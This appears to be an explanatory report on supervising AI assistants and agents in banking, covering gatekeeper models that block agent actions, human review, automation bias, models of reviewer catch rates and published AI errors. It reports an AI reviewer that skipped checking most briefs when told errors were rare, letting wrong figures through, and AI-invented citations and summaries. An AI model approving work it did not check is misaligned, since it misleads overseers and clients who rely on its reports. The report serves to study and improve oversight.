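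Many firms will place a second model between the agent and its tools to approve or block each action. These firms need to monitor what share of proposed actions get a usable decision from that model. In simulated banking tasks in *DFAH-Bench*, 98% of one such model's answers were usable, but only 70% of proposed actions received a usable decision. Most of the rest exceeded a size limit, so the system blocked them automatically before they reached the model.

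Blocking also leaves more tasks unfinished. With simple structural checks alone, the agent completed 121 of 270 scheduled attempts, compared with 81 and 70 with the two gatekeepers. We can't tell from the experiment how many of the blocked actions would have done harm. A bank should therefore have people check a sample of both blocked and approved actions, and count unfinished tasks separately.

If the wealth manager lets the assistant send client notes itself, the wealth manager would need to record which notes the assistant proposed, which passed an approval check, and which left the mail server. A single note sent without approval should suspend sending, even if the note is accurate. The off switch must also remove the assistant's access to the mail server and cancel queued notes, or notes could still reach clients after the engineer has stopped the model.

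## Does human review catch the remaining errors?

Some of the filings assistant's drafts will still contain mistakes after the tests, filters and monitoring. The wealth manager relies on its advisers to notice them before a client reads the drafts. This arrangement is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields, 74% of which depend mainly on human evaluation.

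### Approving each output or watching the system

The OCC's human in the loop approves each output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop watches the system and, as Morrison Foerster summarises the framework, has both the authority and the practical ability to step in. A bank may choose between them according to the consequences of an error, the system's autonomy, whether the bank can undo the result, and the number of outputs. Those factors might lead to these choices:

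| Use | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Note to a client about her shares | In the loop | She may trade before a correction arrives |
| Payment proposed by an agent | In the loop above a set amount | The bank may never recover the money |
| Chatbot answers about fees | On the loop | Clients expect a reply in seconds, and the bank can refund a wrong charge |
| Search in internal policies | On the loop | Thousands of low-risk answers, which staff can check themselves |

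The "practical ability" to step in matters most for agents. A supervisor who sees a wrong payment only after it has settled can't stop it. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), firms told the Bank of England that agentic AI challenges the whole idea of a human in the loop, and wanted more reliance on testing, monitoring and guardrails.

The OCC prepared its own framework with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a person reviewed, edited and approved the content.

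### Why people miss rare errors

In a 2025 paper on the website of the University of Edinburgh's Credit Research Centre, Breeden calls reliance on a human in the loop "one of the great fallacies" in discussions of AI oversight. Breeden draws on three effects from psychology to argue that people are bad at watching for rare events, so human review becomes less effective as a system improves.

People get worse at detecting rare faults the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Breeden cites a 1984 review by Parasuraman, which covered studies of air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance and found that detection fell more sharply when the workload was high. A separate problem is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a shift. Breeden's examples are a 2013 experiment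 with newly trained airport screeners and a 2015 study of people inspecting parts for nuclear weapons.

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of AI-assisted scientific writing, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone accepts false information from the AI, and errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem that the AI missed. An adviser makes an error of commission by approving a false claim that sales are growing, and an error of omission by not noticing that a note leaves out a lawsuit.

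The vigilance and prevalence studies mostly concern signals, images and manufactured parts. The effects they found probably carry over to text, but their size may be different. An adviser who knows the client and the company has more to go on than a screener looking at a stranger's bag, and reads notes between other tasks instead of for hours. People can also be biased against AI. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as AI-generated, but this bias doesn't necessarily help a reviewer find errors such as a wrong number.

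Breeden therefore proposes that a second language model check messages first and send people only the doubtful ones. People would still make the final judgment, but they would be reviewing messages in which faults are common. Breeden's consultancy, Deep Future Analytics, published the paper and stands to benefit if banks see a need for new kinds of monitoring.

### How a better system can weaken the check

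Suppose advisers review 10,000 drafts, of which 200 (2%) are wrong, and catch 70% of the wrong ones. The remaining 60 wrong drafts go out, or 0.6% of all drafts. The lower catch rates in this table are invented to illustrate how the prevalence effect could weaken review.

| Drafts that are wrong | Share reviewers catch | Wrong notes sent per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 60 |
| 1% | 70% | 30 |
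| 1% | 40% | 60 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 15 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 40 |

If reviewers become less careful as errors become rarer, engineers can halve the error rate without any benefit to clients. But once fewer than 0.6% of drafts are wrong, fewer wrong notes go out than at the start, even if nobody checks the drafts. The possible drop in care is therefore a reason not to assume a fixed catch rate, but it is not a reason to prefer a worse system.

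Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reaches a similar result without assuming any lapse of attention. In this model, a checker weighs the minutes spent checking against the cost of a missed error. The chance of finding an error that is present within V minutes is:

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find

Checking is worth the time only if the share of wrong drafts is above a threshold:

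threshold = κ ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through, the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time is about 0.85%. When 10% of drafts are wrong, it is best to check each one for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of the errors. When 2% are wrong, the best time is about four minutes, which catches 58%. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out wrong, so the more accurate system saves time but doesn't protect clients any better. Fewer wrong drafts go out only if the system's own error rate falls below 0.85%, and at that point checking stops.

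The exact figures depend on simple assumptions, such as at most one important error per draft. The model also assumes that the checker knows the true error rate and counts the client's losses as a cost. A busy adviser may not know the error rate or consider the client's losses.

### What happened when professionals worked with AI text

Lijo describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a business problem chosen because it looked ordinary but GPT-4 handled it badly.

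| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to instruct it | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants with the most help were the fastest and the most often wrong. They were using GPT-4, which is now an old model, to solve a problem rather than approving a finished draft. They may have trusted it too much, or they may have made little effort because nothing depended on the answer. Lijo notes that the published data can't separate these explanations.

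Medicine has more evidence on reviewing drafts. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This shows that people can find errors in machine-written text when errors are so common that every reviewer has reason to look for them, but not that they would find one wrong note in 200. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

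In one pilot described in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, clinicians edited a median of only 9% of the text. Researchers examined 356 notes from the pilot and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%. About 5% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

The time savings are uncertain. In a trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025, 17 physicians wrote documents for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing a model's drafts. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports that editing saved about a minute per discharge summary, a difference that could be due to chance, and that referral letters took longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians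 used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and saved time only in some cases. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analysed 146,000 patient conversations concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a reply than writing one.

If a firm buys the assistant to save advisers' time but careful checking uses up most of the time saved, advisers are under pressure to check less in order to meet the time-saving target.

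### Errors that reached readers

Bloomberg News began publishing AI-written summaries of its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen, according to the New York Times (quoted in Roush, 2025, *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*). One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary incorrectly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans (Washington Times, 2025).

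Bloomberg replied that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards and that journalists could remove a summary before or after publication. That doesn't mean a journalist compared every summary with its article, so the errors may have been missed because nobody checked. The 99% figure also doesn't show that every faulty summary was found. Three dozen summaries would be 1% of 3,600, so if Bloomberg had published many more than that by March, either its true rate was better than 99% or some faulty summaries had stayed up. The two news reports describe corrections and removals, with notes to readers, but no change to the review before publication.

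The opinion post *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers* describes a court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that cited nonexistent cases generated by AI. It concludes that if such careful lawyers failed, no human review can work. One filing can't support that conclusion, because the false cases that lawyers find and delete never become public.

Invented references also appear in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compares the share of references that match no known work before and after language models came into use, and treats the increase as a sign of hallucination. Checking whether a cited article exists usually takes a minute or two, so many of these references probably stayed in the papers because nobody tried to open them.

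### Which remedies help reviewers?

Running an automatic detector first can raise the share of errors in the text that people review. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a study of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, experts had found hallucinations in 20 of 1,161 real reviews. A specially trained detector narrowed the set to 272 reviews, including all 20. This raised the share with a hallucination from 1.7% to 7.4%, which should make human readers more alert. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only about 20 reviews but missed three of the hallucinations.

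The timing of checks also matters. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 planted hallucinations as AI systems turned research notes into a finished text. Two detectors together caught 97.7% at the first stage and 76.3% at the last. The filings assistant should therefore check a revenue figure right after extracting it, before the model turns it into a sentence about growth. As part of ordinary monitoring, people still need to review a sample of the answers that pass.

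**Links to the exact passage.** In Lijo's model, easier checking means fewer wrong drafts are sent. If the average time to find an error fell from five minutes to two and a half, the share of wrong drafts sent would halve, from 0.85% to 0.42%. The evidence from tests with people is weaker. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered 19 questions about each patient in 9.45 minutes with an AI summary and 10.30 without, which is not a reliable difference.

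Links to sources also help catch errors only if the reviewer opens them. Lijo had an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check briefs containing nine figures from SEC filings, with a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. The reviewer checked everything and let no errors through when it was told the true rate. When it was told that only 3% were wrong, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat the stated error rate as unverified didn't help. The reviewer fixed the error whenever it opened a line that exposed it.

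Human advisers may behave differently, but the wealth manager could apply the lesson with little effort. It could show the Norvane table, with its column headings, beside the draft instead of linking to a 200-page report. It could also avoid telling advisers that the assistant is "98% accurate".

The firm can plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the advisers find. This makes errors less rare and lets the firm measure the catch rate instead of guessing it. If advisers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 55% to 82%. Software must stop every planted error from reaching a client, whether or not the adviser notices it.

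The planted errors also need to resemble real ones. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer caught figures taken from another company 89% of the time, but other kinds of wrong figure only 44% to 67%. A firm that planted only figures from other companies would therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

**Second readers.** In the example above, a second reader who also caught 70% of errors, independently of the first, would cut the share of drafts that go out wrong from 0.6% to 0.18%. But a second reader, like a second filter, will tend to miss the same difficult errors as the first. If the second reader caught only 40% of the errors the first one missed, the share would be 0.36%.

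Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether AI systems could find them. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up across readers. For a high-risk client note, it would make sense to give the second reader a different job, such as checking the note against a list of risks it must mention, and to hide the first reader's verdict.

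**Limits on volume.** *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. At that speed, an adviser could review about 13 notes an hour. Someone who approves 60 an hour almost certainly isn't opening the filings. There is little direct evidence for any particular limit, so a firm would do best to set its own by planting errors and finding the speed at which reviewers start to catch a smaller share of them.

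Accuracy alone doesn't show how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%, a difference of 960 reviews for every 10,000 tasks.

Reviewers also need to maintain their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people learn to oversee a task by doing it, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. Advisers could write a few notes each month without the assistant, which would also prepare them to work when it is switched off.

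### What a signature is worth

The adviser's approval is still useful when the catch rate is poor. Some rules require a person's approval however many errors that person catches. At US brokers, for example, a principal must approve most retail communications. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework, AI doesn't change a bank's underlying legal obligations. A named approver also gives clients someone to complain to and regulators someone to question. Being named gives the approver, unlike a detector, a reason to refuse a note they can't defend.

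The value of a reviewer's signature depends on whether the reviewer had a real chance to find the error. An article summarised in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's JOLT Digest argues that having a human present is not enough. It would require the firm deploying a system to set up genuine collaboration between people and AI, the developer to show that the system is technically robust, and both to monitor it and report failures.

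The wealth manager's approval record should include the draft, the filing passage shown on screen, the adviser's changes and the time spent. If the retired teacher complained, a record of four minutes and two corrections would help to show that the firm had supervised the note. A record of 60 approvals in an hour would support her complaint, and the firm might be tempted to blame an adviser for a workload it had set.
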